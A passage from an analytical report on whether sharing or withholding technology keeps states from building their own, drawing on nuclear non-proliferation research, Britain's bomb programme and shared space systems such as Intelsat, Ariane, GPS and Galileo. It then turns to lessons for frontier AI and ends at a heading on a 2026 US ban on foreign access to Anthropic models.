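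The new bodies are unlikely to produce such a case, because they don't control the leading systems. A seat in Geneva, for example, gives Brazil no vote on what Anthropic or OpenAI releases. China had a seat there and was founding its own organisation in the same month that Moonshot released Kimi K3, but this is weak evidence of how it would act if it had a vote in an American project.

Having a say in general principles has not ended national ambitions either. France joined all seven initiatives in the UN's count and has still backed a domestic developer, Mistral. Rich countries are more likely both to join such initiatives and to build their own systems, so this does not show that joining leads countries to build.

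A formal vote in a joint project, like the one Forethought proposes for America's allies, would be a much stronger test. Even then, an ally might give up its own programme because the vote secured its access, without having any view on whether the project was legitimate.

### Effective clubs that outsiders reject

An arrangement can work well without much legitimacy. *New Multilateralism (2021)* describes the spread of small, informal groups of states, including the Financial Action Task Force, which a few governments set up in 1989 to fight money laundering. The task force publishes lists of countries with weak controls. Many countries outside the group have changed their laws to stay off the lists, although they had little say in the standards. They need access to international banks, so they comply whether or not they think the group has the right to judge them.

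The countries that make advanced chips and chipmaking machines could form a similar club for AI. Their restrictions could make frontier systems much harder to build, even if nobody was persuaded that they were fair. Adding more members might make the club more legitimate, but it would also slow decisions and give more governments a chance to leak technology or block enforcement.

A club that outsiders reject has to keep control of something they need, and excluding them gives them a reason to find a substitute. InfoCom reports that Nvidia, by its own account, is now effectively shut out of China's market for data-centre chips, and that this has helped its competitors attract more customers and developers. Those customers may just need chips, whatever they think of American policy. Resentment could add to the effort to find substitutes, but unequal terms don't always lead states to reject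 an agreement. The Non-Proliferation Treaty let five states keep nuclear weapons, and nearly all the others still signed it.

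## Did sharing civilian nuclear technology slow the spread of the bomb?

States that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons promised never to acquire them. In return, they could expect help with reactors, nuclear medicine and other civilian uses of the technology. This is the closest precedent for offering other countries a share of AI in exchange for restraint, and it has lasted long enough for political scientists to test it statistically. Their results conflict, partly because nuclear help can mean anything from a physics course to a plant that makes bomb material.

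### From secrecy to Atoms for Peace

After the Second World War, the United States tried to keep its nuclear knowledge to itself. The Soviet Union tested a bomb anyway in 1949, and Britain in 1952. In December 1953 President Eisenhower changed course and proposed sharing civilian nuclear technology. People still use the name of his speech, "Atoms for Peace", for open nuclear aid in general.

Eisenhower wanted the United States and the Soviet Union to donate fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction, to an international stockpile. Other countries could draw on it for research and electricity. *The Evolution of a Nonproliferation Icon* (Davenport, 2022), a review of Elisabeth Roehrlich's history of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), reports that he also hoped the donations would limit the future Soviet arsenal. The United States dropped the stockpile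 plan during negotiations, but the IAEA opened in 1957 to spread civilian nuclear technology and check that nobody diverted it to weapons.

The checks, known as safeguards, started slowly. The agency hired its first inspector two years after it opened and made its first inspection in 1962. Developing countries suspected that the great powers wanted safeguards to keep the benefits of the technology for themselves. In Davenport's summary of the history, controlling what states did with the technology required giving them access to it.

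The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, offered this exchange to nearly every state. The five states that had already tested weapons could keep them but had to negotiate towards disarmament. All other members had to accept IAEA inspections and kept the right to peaceful nuclear technology. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined.

The treaty's bargain could weaken a state's desire for a bomb but also make the state better able to build one, because civilian and military nuclear technology overlap. A power reactor produces plutonium as it runs, and a reprocessing plant can extract that plutonium for a bomb. An enrichment plant can make reactor fuel, which is usually less than 5% uranium-235, or enrich uranium to about 90%, which is suitable for weapons.

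Nine states have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than many people feared in the 1960s, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) may not be the reason. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* explains that states choose whether to join, so the data can't show whether a member gave up plans for a bomb or never had any. Many researchers have therefore asked the narrower question of whether states that received more nuclear help were more likely to seek weapons.

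### What happened to the countries that got help

Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, analysed more than 2,000 bilateral civilian nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. He found that countries receiving help were more likely to start a weapons programme and more likely to finish one, especially if they faced a security threat. The risk rose even with help that suppliers considered innocuous, such as training scientists or providing a research reactor.

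The likely reason is that civilian nuclear help makes a bomb cheaper and quicker to build. A government that would never have started a weapons program from nothing might start one after a border war if it already had trained physicists and a reactor.

The standard example is India, which made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor that Canada had supplied, using heavy water from the United States. *Proliferation Implications of Civil Nuclear Cooperation* (Hymans, 2011) quotes the arms-control expert Joseph Cirincione on the Indian bomb: "We basically gave it to them." Iran shows how a supplier can regret helping an ally. Between 1957 and 1979, the United States gave Iran a research reactor, enriched uranium to fuel it, and "hot cells", which can be used to produce plutonium (Fuhrmann, *Iran's Nuclear Program*). The alliance ended with the Iranian revolution, but Iran kept the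 equipment and the training.

These cases don't prove that the help caused the weapons programmes, because suppliers choose whom to help. In other work, Fuhrmann found that suppliers favour their allies and the enemies of their enemies, and that democracies also favour other democracies. A state that shares an enemy with its supplier often has a dangerous neighbour, and so has a reason to want a bomb even without a reactor. An ally may need a bomb less because it already has a nuclear-armed protector. Depending on which group received more help, the choice of recipients could make nuclear help look more or less dangerous than it was.

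Researchers can adjust for known rivalries and alliances, but not for secret plans. A government that has already decided to build a bomb has a good reason to sign every civilian agreement it can get, in which case the decision causes the agreement.

In *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2010), Christoph Bluth, Matthew Kroenig, Rensselaer Lee and William Sailor responded to Fuhrmann's article. In his own research, Kroenig attributes proliferation to a much narrower kind of help, "sensitive" assistance, meaning transfers of bomb designs or of enrichment or reprocessing technology. If he is right, a supplier can share reactors and training fairly safely as long as it withholds a few critical items, whereas Fuhrmann's argument implies that no kind of nuclear help is completely safe.

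A third researcher, Philipp Bleek, found support for neither view. In some of his models, countries that received civilian help were significantly less likely to acquire weapons, but Hymans reports that Bleek didn't believe the help could have had this effect and suspected his models had left something out.

Brown and Kaplow (2014), in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, tested the treaty's bargain more directly by studying the IAEA's own aid to its members. Using data on projects since 1972, they found that states receiving help with the nuclear fuel cycle, which includes enrichment and reprocessing, were significantly more likely to seek nuclear weapons. This counts against the view that the aid discouraged states from seeking the bomb. But a state that secretly wanted a bomb would also be likely to request this kind of help, so, as with Fuhrmann's result, the aid may not have caused the interest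 in weapons.

### Why power stations rarely led to bombs

Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, looked at countries that were building or running nuclear power stations. He recorded each country's status in every year from 1954 to 2000 and checked whether it started a weapons programme the following year. The table gives his results, with the numbers of programmes calculated from his percentages.

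| Country's situation in a given year | Years observed, all countries | Weapons programmes started | Chance of starting one per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No power reactor running | 5,606 | 14 | 0.25% |
| Power reactor running | 592 | 1 | 0.17% |
| No power reactor running or under construction | 5,418 | 11 | 0.20% |
| Power reactor running or under construction | 780 | 4 | 0.51% |

Countries that build power reactors also tend to be richer and more industrial, which helps with building bombs, so the last two rows may overstate the danger of nuclear energy. When Miller adjusted for wealth and industry, the odds of starting a weapons programme were only 40% higher in countries with a reactor running or under construction, and the difference was far from statistically significant. For a country with a 0.2% chance of starting a programme each year, raising the odds by 40% would increase its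 chance over 30 years from about 6% to about 8%. In the same model, the odds were about seven times higher in countries with basic industrial capacity.

Miller ran nine main models, using three definitions of an energy programme and three sets of adjustments. The effect was not statistically significant at the 95% level in any of them, and in seven, energy programmes were associated with a slightly lower risk.

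With only 15 weapons programmes to study, however, a single country can change the results considerably. Before any adjustment for wealth or industry, the odds of starting a weapons programme were about 2.7 times as high in countries with a reactor running or under construction. Leaving out Iran, whose power programme was dormant when its weapons programme began, reduces this to about 2.1. The data can't rule out a moderate effect in either direction, but they make a large one unlikely.

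They are even weaker evidence on whether power reactors help a country that already wants a bomb to build one. Of the nine countries that sought weapons while they had an energy programme, four succeeded: France, India, Pakistan and South Africa. Of the eight without one, three succeeded: China, Israel and North Korea. North Korea could be counted in the first group instead, because a foreign consortium briefly started building a power reactor there. That would change the success rates from 44% with a programme and 38% without to 50% and 29%.

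Miller and Fuhrmann could both be right, because they measured different things. More than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements on nuclear power but never started building a power reactor. An agreement alone may give a country little more than knowledge. A working power station also ties the country to foreign suppliers for decades and brings in inspectors, and Miller thinks these constraints offset much of the extra ability to build a bomb.

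When Miller was writing, 31 countries had working nuclear energy programmes, but only 12 made the fuel that most power reactors use. Eleven of those 12 belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporters that sets conditions on nuclear trade. In 1978 the United States stopped nuclear exports to countries that refused safeguards on all their nuclear facilities, including those it hadn't supplied, and the group adopted the same rule in 1992. A country that sought a bomb could therefore lose the fuel for its power stations.

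Nuclear energy programmes also attract foreign intelligence agencies, which can watch their regular purchases from foreign firms, large buildings and known scientists. Weapons programmes in countries that avoided nuclear power were sometimes harder to detect. In 1983 the CIA concluded that Iraq could build a bomb by the 1990s only if it soon got a sizeable reactor from abroad. Iraq instead developed enrichment technology largely in secret, and was probably a few years from a crude weapon when the 1991 Gulf War ended the programme.

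If Miller's explanation is correct, civilian nuclear energy restrained states mainly by making them easier to watch and giving them something to lose, and it could do this even if they were dissatisfied with their place in the world. The restraint also depended on suppliers being willing to cut off customers, and for the United States those customers were sometimes allies.

### How sharing can drain a weapons programme

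Most studies assume that the recipient gets whatever technology a supplier gives. Hymans calls this the "give-get" model and thinks it is wrong, because a country can own a reactor without having people able and willing to use it for a bomb. Much technical skill comes only from hands-on experience, which a supplier may not be able or willing to pass on. Foreign contacts also give scientists other career options, so a physicist who has trained abroad can emigrate or argue with the government more safely than one with no prospects elsewhere.

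Hymans's main case is Yugoslavia under Tito, which received generous nuclear help from the United States, the Soviet Union and Western Europe in the 1950s and 1960s. Controls were so loose that suppliers exported weapons-grade uranium as research fuel. Yugoslavia's weapons programme collapsed despite this help, which suggests that foreign help does not reliably produce bombs. Many of the programme's scientists left or resisted the regime's plans, and Hymans thinks their foreign ties hastened the collapse.

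A case study of one country can show that sharing sometimes weakens a weapons programme, but not how often. Hymans says sharing helped some states towards the bomb and held back others. The effect depends on whether scientists can leave and whether life abroad is better. India, for example, received a lot of foreign training and still kept enough capable people to build a bomb.

AI talent is similarly moving from China to the United States, but people who stay in China can download the work of those who left.

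### Protection, punishment and home-made centrifuges

If a state wants a bomb because it fears invasion, a nuclear-armed ally's promise of protection addresses that fear directly, while civilian nuclear technology does little to reduce it. Miller lists 28 countries that had nuclear energy programmes between 1945 and 2009 but never actively pursued a bomb, and at least half of them were allies of the United States or the Soviet Union for much of that time. The alliances may explain their restraint better than the energy programmes do. Miller adjusted for alliances in some of his models and still found no clear effect of energy programmes, but this doesn't establish how much civilian technology would have achieved without the alliances.

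Monteiro and Debs (2014), in *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation Appendix*, set out rules for classifying potential nuclear states by the threat they faced, their strength relative to their adversaries, and the protection they had from allies. The rules don't include civilian nuclear help, which reflects a view that security matters most. But nobody can directly measure how much a government trusted its protector.

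South Korea started a weapons programme in the early 1970s, after the United States withdrew a division of troops. In 1975 and 1976, Washington threatened both the alliance and the financing of a South Korean power reactor. Seoul then cancelled its order for a French reprocessing plant, though some weapons research continued for a time. The civilian programme gave Washington some of its leverage, but Seoul had originally sought the bomb because it doubted American protection.

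That was one of five cases in the 1970s in which the United States opposed exports of enrichment or reprocessing technology. The others were in Brazil, Iran, Pakistan and Taiwan. In each case, according to Miller, Washington at least partly succeeded in blocking the exports or getting stronger safeguards. This made a bomb harder to build, but Pakistan still built one, using centrifuge designs that the engineer A. Q. Khan had taken from Urenco, a European enrichment consortium.

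Some states didn't need stolen designs either. In a 2014 study, Scott Kemp showed that a country with fairly modest technical skills could develop its own gas centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. Miller reports Kemp's finding that most countries that did so escaped detection at the time. A centrifuge plant needs no reactor and gives off almost no signs outsiders could detect. Withholding help would at most have delayed such countries, and offering it would have made little difference to what they could eventually build.

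Kemp's finding weakens the case against sharing, because suppliers aren't responsible for skills that recipients would have acquired anyway. It also makes whether a state wants the bomb more important, since more states could have built bombs than did. But it doesn't show whether civilian help, alliances, sanctions or lack of interest kept the others from building them.

### Britain, shut out and let back in

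Britain is a useful case because the United States excluded it for reasons that had little to do with British plans. Britain had worked on the bomb before the United States took the lead. In the Quebec Agreement of 1943, Churchill and Roosevelt combined their countries' efforts and agreed not to use the bomb without each other's consent. About two dozen scientists from Britain's mission worked at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the weapon. In 1944 Roosevelt promised Churchill that full cooperation would continue after the war.

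Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 without knowing about the secret promises. The law, usually called the McMahon Act, banned sharing nuclear weapons information with any foreign country. Britain went from partner to outsider in under three years. In January 1948, it also gave up its right to be consulted about using the bomb.

By then Britain had decided to build its own bomb. When ministers discussed a uranium enrichment plant in October 1946, the two responsible for the economy objected to the cost. Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, insisted that Britain needed a bomb with a British flag on it. He said he didn't want an American counterpart to speak to any future foreign secretary the way his had just spoken to him. A small group of ministers formally approved the bomb in January 1947, and Britain tested one off the coast of Australia in October 1952.

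The McMahon Act probably strengthened the case for a British bomb project by removing the main alternative, and it certainly made the project slower and more expensive, but it was not the only reason Britain built the bomb. In December 1945, eight months before the Act became law, the government had approved a reactor to make plutonium, and the military already wanted nuclear weapons. Bevin also argued for a British bomb on grounds of status and independence, which continued access to American laboratories might not have provided.

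But wartime participation clearly made Britain better able to build a bomb. William Penney, who led the design of the British weapon, had worked at Los Alamos, and he and his colleagues reconstructed much of what they had learned there. Klaus Fuchs, another member of the mission, had been passing secrets to the Soviet Union, and his arrest in 1950 wrecked talks about restoring cooperation.

The United States resumed nuclear weapons cooperation with Britain only after Britain had developed its own weapons. Britain tested a powerful hydrogen bomb in November 1957, a month after the Soviet launch of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, had alarmed Washington. In 1958 Congress amended the McMahon Act to let the government share weapon designs with allies that had already made "substantial progress" on their own. Only Britain qualified, and it signed a mutual defence agreement with the United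 States that July.

Inclusion changed how Britain made and used its nuclear weapons, but didn't lead Britain to give them up. Britain adopted an American warhead design and carried out 24 underground tests in Nevada. In 1960 it cancelled Blue Streak, its own long-range missile, and planned to buy the American Skybolt missile instead. When the United States cancelled Skybolt in 1962, Britain had no ready replacement and had to negotiate for Polaris submarine missiles. Its submarines now carry American Trident missiles with British-made warheads.

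So a share in the leader's programme reduced duplication and made an ally more dependent, but it came too late to stop the ally from getting a bomb. The condition for sharing also rewarded the behaviour that the United States wanted to discourage in others, because an ally that had built nothing, as the United States wished, would have received no weapon designs.

Nobody can say whether an earlier offer would have worked better. Britain might have accepted a guaranteed supply of American bombs under joint control and saved the cost of building its own, or it might have accepted and still built a small arsenal as insurance. After what happened to the 1943 and 1944 promises, British ministers had good reason to doubt that an American supply would last.

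### The treaty in 2026

The bargain is under more strain now than at almost any time since 1970. In May 2026, diplomats from 130 states ended four weeks of talks without agreeing on a statement, making this the third NPT review conference in a row to fail. A major obstacle was a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). Iran rejected the sentence and objected that the text no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on nuclear sites under IAEA safeguards. Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) reports that experts think the treaty survives with less legitimacy.

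In October, Iran was still a member of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) but was considering leaving, which requires three months' notice (Zee News, *Is Iran getting closer to its first nuke?*). By November, Iranian MPs were also debating a possible change in nuclear doctrine (Euronews, *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT*, 2026). The head of the parliament's national security committee later said parliament could pass a withdrawal law quickly if Iran's leaders decided to leave (Kommersant, *Парламент Ирана готов «в кратчайшие сроки» выйти из ДНЯО*).

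Governments can draw opposite lessons from the attacks on Iran. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, thinks they show that rulers with nuclear ambitions should negotiate. The Economist's *Arms race would start a nuclear chain reaction* quotes a European diplomat who points out that the rulers of Iran, Iraq and Libya all negotiated with the West over their nuclear programmes and are dead, while North Korea's Kim Jong Un built a bomb and is alive. A government that draws the second lesson won't see a better offer of civilian technology as a reason not to build a bomb.

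Several countries, including American allies such as Germany, Japan and South Korea, were reportedly debating nuclear weapons in private. Asked about the reports, Grossi said that such discussions were happening. Japan and South Korea have had advanced civilian nuclear industries for decades, and their access to the technology is secure enough, but their confidence in American protection has weakened. Discussing a bomb is still far from building one, and any respectable country that broke the treaty would still risk enormous economic and diplomatic damage.

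### What carries over to AI

Nuclear inspectors can check for missing material by comparing how much plutonium a plant should contain with how much it does contain. The IAEA treats about 8 kilograms as enough for one bomb. Model weights can't be checked this way, because copying them leaves the original in place and creates no physical material to measure. Chips are the nearest equivalent to fissile material, but counting them doesn't reveal what they are running, and a state needs far fewer of them to use a stolen model than to train one.

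The line between peaceful and military use is also clearer for uranium than for AI. Iran has enriched uranium to 60%, far more than a normal power station needs, which worries other governments even if Iran has no plans for a bomb. There is no similar threshold for telling a harmless AI model from a dangerous one. So if Fuhrmann is right that even research reactors and training increased the risk of nuclear weapons, sharing AI should increase recipients' military abilities even more.

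The nuclear bargain is harder to copy for AI. A country could give up the bomb and still have all the electricity that nuclear power can provide, but giving up frontier AI means giving up the technology that earns the money, unless someone else supplies it on good terms. Companies also have their own reasons to build AI because they can sell it to ordinary customers, which was never true of atomic bombs. This stronger commercial motive gives AI suppliers one advantage, since they can partly satisfy it with cheap access or a share of profits.

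Miller's explanation of nuclear restraint suggests that the form of sharing could matter more than the amount. Access to a model that runs in the leader's data centres is like imported reactor fuel, because the supplier can monitor some of its use and cut off the supply. Handing over the weights is more like teaching a country to build centrifuges, because the recipient keeps what it was given after the relationship ends.

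The comparison with reactor fuel has a serious weakness, though. Nuclear suppliers could use fuel as leverage because nearly all of them belonged to one group and a customer they cut off had few other sources. An AI customer that loses access can switch to a free Chinese model, so the leader's threat to withdraw access is effective only to the extent that its models are better than the best free ones.

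## What happened when states were let into, or kept out of, shared space systems?

Space systems resemble AI more than nuclear weapons do, because companies sell space services to ordinary customers and armies use much the same technology. Since the 1960s, states have shared, or refused to share, communications satellites, rocket launches, navigation signals and space stations. Several countries that were outside a shared system, or unhappy inside it, built their own. If a country was already planning its own system when others excluded it, the exclusion can't have been its original reason for building.

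### A club for communications satellites

Intelsat, founded in 1964, owned the first global network of communications satellites. The United States could have built a network alone, but it set up Intelsat with Western European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), which proposes a similar body for AGI, explains that the US government wanted influence in developing countries, which a purely commercial network would probably have neglected.

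Members put up capital and paid for the channels they used. In return they got satellite service, a share of the income, and free use of inventions from jointly funded work. The treaty excluded launchers from this exchange, so members could learn to build satellites but not the rockets to carry them.

Each member's votes depended on its expected telephone traffic. The founding treaty, printed in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), gave the United States 61% and Britain, the next largest member, 8.4%. Newcomers could hold at most 17% between them, so the American share could not fall below about 50.6% (61 × 0.83) as they joined. The United States could decide ordinary questions alone, but 14 kinds of decision, including budgets and large contracts, needed the support of partners with another 12.5%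 of the votes. For some decisions about the early satellites, that requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days of deadlock. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5%, so the United States could then pass those decisions with their support, and Europe could delay them but not block them.

The Europeans accepted these terms partly because they were temporary. Everyone expected the American lead to shrink before members negotiated a permanent agreement. That agreement came into force in February 1973 and barred any member from casting more than 40% of the votes, according to the United Nations' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981). The agreement also gave Comsat, the American company that managed the network, only six more years in the job.

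The Soviet Union stayed out, though the United States had invited it to talk. *Energy, Diplomacy, and Global Issues*, a State Department collection of official papers, records American approaches from February 1963. The Soviet Union agreed to talks a year later. The department's legal adviser then recommended holding them in June 1964, when negotiations with Europe would be far enough along to make Soviet participation less risky.

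The Soviet Union had little need for an international network, because most of its long-distance traffic was domestic. It launched its own communications satellite in 1965, proposed an international system called Intersputnik in 1968, and founded it with eight allies in 1971. Intersputnik stayed tiny, while Intelsat, according to SNAC's *International Telecommunications Satellite Consortium*, grew from 11 countries to more than 80 by 1973.

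### Satisfied members or incapable ones?

Intelsat kept a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for over a decade. The Europeans had at first considered threatening to set up a rival, but dropped the idea because they lacked the technology. An American position paper of February 1964 also judged that Europe was several years from launching a communications satellite on its own rocket, and many years from a competitive system. Intelsat's near-monopoly therefore may not show that a share in the network removed its members' wish to build another.

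The United States tried to preserve this advantage. *NSAM 338* (1965), a presidential directive, barred government agencies from giving help that would significantly encourage other countries to develop their own communications satellites. Any country that wanted American help with satellites or launchers had to promise in writing to follow Intelsat's rules. Members therefore took part in the shared system but were also subject to export controls, so it is hard to credit either one for the lack of rivals.

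The monopoly weakened as other countries gained the technology. France and West Germany had a satellite in orbit by 1974, and European telephone authorities set up a regional organisation, Eutelsat, in 1977. In 1984 even the United States allowed American companies to compete with Intelsat.

Membership may still have affected what these countries built. The Soviet Union, which had the technology but no share in Intelsat, founded an international rival. Western Europe had the technology by the 1980s, but it already owned a share of Intelsat and built a regional network while remaining a member. A country that owned part of one global network had less to gain from another. This is only weak evidence that membership restrained anyone, though, because a second global network might not have paid for itself anyway.

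Participation gave poorer members a communications satellite service. A 1966 presidential order, *U.S. Assistance in the Early Establishment of Communications Satellite Service*, directed American agencies to help these states build ground stations. The help was valuable, but it didn't prevent any rival systems, because these states couldn't have built their own.

### Two members build their own satellite

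France and West Germany agreed in June 1967 to build a communications satellite called Symphonie, although both were founding members of Intelsat. According to the CIA's *The Symphonie Communications Satellite Program* (1970), both governments wanted to catch up with the American aerospace industry and win more of Intelsat's contracts, while France in particular also wanted prestige and influence and hoped to carry telephone and television traffic for French-speaking Africa. Using American satellites would have done very little to achieve these aims.

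Intelsat's contracts were a serious grievance. It was supposed to spread work among members in proportion to their shares, but only when bids were comparable in price and quality, which favoured experienced American firms. Companies outside the United States received none of the work on the first generation of Intelsat satellites, 3% on the second, 6% on the third and 28–37% on the fourth. The CIA thought Symphonie had probably helped increase their share of the fourth. Symphonie's backers also helped persuade Intelsat to allow regional networks that were technically compatible and wouldn't do it "significant economic harm".

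Starting a rival project therefore seems to have won France and Germany better terms, much as building its own bomb won Britain access to American warhead designs. But the project's estimated cost rose from $40 million in 1967 to almost $130 million in 1970, and its planned launch slipped from 1969 to 1973.

The two countries had each been working on a satellite before they combined their projects, and neither had been expelled from Intelsat. American limits on technical help may have strengthened their wish for independence, but no amount of access would easily have satisfied their industrial ambitions.

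### How Europe came to build Ariane

Europe was planning a launcher before its dispute with Washington over launching Symphonie. The satellite's builders designed it for Europa II, a rocket that several European countries were developing together, and France had launched a satellite on its own rocket, Diamant, in 1965.

The United States initially saw some advantage in those plans. Rostow (1966), in *Policy Concerning US Cooperation with the European Launcher Development Organization (ELDO)*, told officials to make it known that America would help the European rocket programme, provided Europe didn't use the technology in nuclear missiles or in communications satellites that broke Intelsat's rules. American officials hoped a civilian rocket would absorb money and engineers that might otherwise go into military ones. But France still tested its first nuclear-capable ballistic missiles in 1967.

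In October 1968, NASA said it would launch Symphonie for a fee if both sides agreed the satellite was experimental. Symphonie's directors took this as a refusal to launch any European communications satellite for regular service.

A year later NASA invited Europe to help develop the Space Shuttle and other future projects. NASA's head, Thomas Paine, hoped Europe would then abandon its troubled launcher. Europe would have to pay at least 10% of the Shuttle's development costs, or about $1 billion over ten years. The chief European negotiator, Théodore Lefèvre, thought this was roughly what a European launcher would cost. Europe couldn't afford both, so it wanted a guarantee that America would launch its satellites.

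In October 1970 the Europeans understood that Washington would launch their communications satellites unless two-thirds of Intelsat's members objected. In February 1971 Washington clarified that two-thirds would have to approve. Comsat and the American aerospace industry had lobbied for tougher terms. A European government that gave up its rocket would have depended on a promise whose terms had changed within four months.

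Europe's space research organisation then decided to use European rockets if they cost no more than 125% of the foreign price. That limit would no longer apply if the United States refused a launch. So reliable access to American launches would have limited what Europe was willing to pay for its own rockets, but it wouldn't have removed the wish for them.

American offers affected some countries more than others. Britain was content to use American rockets. West Germany lost interest in a European launcher after Europa II failed in November 1971, and preferred to build Spacelab, a laboratory that would fly inside the Shuttle. France and Belgium continued to support a European launcher.

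In December 1972 France proposed a new rocket, later called Ariane, and asked its partners to pay only 40% of the cost, according to ESA's *Thirty-five years of Ariane*. Ministers approved it in July 1973 as part of a bargain that also included Spacelab for Germany and a maritime satellite for Britain.

Several people involved in Ariane later gave American policy much of the credit for it. ESA's *The origins of Ariane* (2009) quotes Charles Hanin, then Belgium's science minister, who called the American launch conditions "totally unacceptable" because they would have confined European satellites to serving Europe. ArianeGroup's *The genesis of Ariane 1* attributes the whole programme to the American conditions for launching Symphonie. André Lebeau, a former head of the French space agency, believed ministers would never have approved Ariane if the United States had sold Symphonie's launches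 without special conditions.

These accounts leave out how long some Europeans had wanted their own rocket. Competing demands from European governments had hampered earlier attempts (Venditti, 2019). American conditions helped the plan's French supporters persuade everyone else, but they probably did not create the plan. The United States did launch Symphonie in December 1974, after France and Germany had confirmed that it was experimental. By then Europe was already building Ariane, which first flew in 1979. In 1986 Ariane was the Shuttle's top competitor and was carrying satellites for Intelsat, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Europe Satellite-Orbiter Falters and Is Destroyed*.

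### Free navigation signals

The Global Positioning System (GPS) is a network of American military satellites whose civilian signal anyone can use for free. President Reagan promised civilian access in 1983, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed off course. But foreign users had no say in how the system worked. Until May 2000 the United States deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate than the military one.

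Europe decided to build its own system, Galileo, even though it had free access to GPS. The European Commission proposed Galileo in 1999, and ministers approved its development in March 2002, almost two years after the civilian GPS signal improved. GPS met the needs of most drivers and airlines, but the ministers wanted a system under civilian control that no foreign military could switch off. They also wanted work for European companies. Galileo also has an encrypted signal for governments.

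China joined Galileo in 2003 and promised €200 million. It had already approved its own system, BeiDou, in 1994 and launched two of its satellites in 2000. A retired Chinese officer later blamed a loss of GPS signals for missiles that went astray near Taiwan in 1996, but even if he was right, that was two years after China approved BeiDou.

China started work on a larger version of BeiDou in 2004, while it was still a partner in Galileo. Europe kept China out of security decisions and, after taking over the full cost of Galileo in 2007–08, largely reserved the main contracts for European firms. China completed its global system in 2020. Its disappointment with Galileo may have made BeiDou seem more urgent, but taking part in Galileo had not led China to stop building its own system. Participation may have helped BeiDou, since China reportedly bought atomic clocks from one of Galileo's Swiss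 suppliers.

Britain is a better test of exclusion because it lost its place in Galileo for a reason unrelated to satellites. British companies had helped build the system, but Britain lost access to the encrypted signal and the most sensitive contracts by leaving the European Union. In August 2018 the government set aside £92 million to plan a British alternative. It dropped the plan in September 2020, when the estimated cost was £3–5 billion. Exclusion made Britain want its own system, but not enough to pay for one, especially as it could still use America's military GPS signal.

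### Space stations

China has never been a partner in the International Space Station, which the United States runs with Russia, Canada, Japan and a group of European countries. In April 2011 Congress passed the Wolf Amendment, which barred NASA from spending money on bilateral cooperation with China unless Congress specifically authorised it. China launched a small test station, Tiangong-1, that September, and completed a permanent station, Tiangong, in 2022.

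China decided to build the Tiangong space station before the amendment passed. Its leaders approved a three-stage programme in September 1992 that was to end with a permanent station, and they authorised the station's construction in 2010. Tiangong is therefore not proof that the amendment backfired, as people sometimes claim, although the amendment may have removed any remaining chance that China would change its mind.

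Earlier exclusion might have mattered more. In 2007 a Chinese deputy minister said China hoped to join the International Space Station. If the partners had agreed, China might have built a smaller station or started later. But it had already sent its own astronauts into orbit, and it might have used membership to gain experience, as it seems to have done with Galileo.

Russia's inclusion had a much clearer effect. Russia knew more about running space stations than anyone, and it planned to replace its station, Mir, with Mir-2. In 1993 it agreed to join the American-led project instead, and the core module of Mir-2 became part of the International Space Station. Russia thus gave up a rival station that it had the skills to build, although it was desperately short of money and might never have finished Mir-2 anyway. The US government also hoped the work would discourage Russian engineers from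 selling missile expertise abroad.

### Civilian services and military uses

The table includes Britain's abandoned navigation system, which shows the effect of exclusion even though it was never built.

| Shared system | Country or group that wanted its own | Did it plan to build before it was excluded? |
|---|---|---|
| Intelsat | Soviet Union: Intersputnik | Unclear; it had satellites of its own but proposed Intersputnik later |
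| Intelsat | France and West Germany: Symphonie | They were members |
| American rocket launches | Western Europe: Ariane | Yes, though American conditions helped win approval |
| GPS | European Union: Galileo | It had free civilian access |
| Galileo | China: BeiDou | Yes, by about a decade |
| Galileo | Britain: a national system, later dropped | No |
| International Space Station | China: Tiangong | Probably; its plan was older than the final partnership |

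Only Britain's plan clearly began as a response to exclusion. In the other cases, the country usually wanted its own system already, though exclusion may have changed how quickly it built one or how many partners supported it.

The cases moderately support the view that participation in shared civilian services makes states less likely to build their own. Dozens of countries used Intelsat without trying to replace it, although most could not have done so. Britain and West Germany could have put more money into a European rocket but were willing to rely on American ones. Participation did much less to discourage governments that wanted their own space industry, and France and West Germany built the Symphonie satellites partly to get more out of Intelsat.

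The evidence that participation discourages rival systems is much weaker where a system has military uses. Europe built Galileo even though GPS was free and most European governments were American allies. China joined Galileo as a partner but still built its own global system, BeiDou. Intelsat partly avoided this problem because armed forces set up their own satellite networks, so members didn't have to trust it with their most sensitive messages. Civilian and military AI would be harder to separate.

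The United States also had more control over satellites than it has over AI. Until Ariane flew, other Western countries had almost no way to launch a large communications satellite except on an American rocket. The allies in the AI chip supply chain could demand better terms than Europe got in 1964.

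## What have states done when access to frontier AI was offered or cut off?

On 12 June 2026 the US government barred all foreigners, including citizens of its closest allies, from Anthropic's two newest AI models. The order is a useful test because it had little to do with what any other country was building. If unreliable access makes states build their own systems, some should have started or enlarged a programme soon afterwards. Many politicians called for that, but most of the money and laws they could point to came from plans made before the order.

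### Nineteen days without Fable

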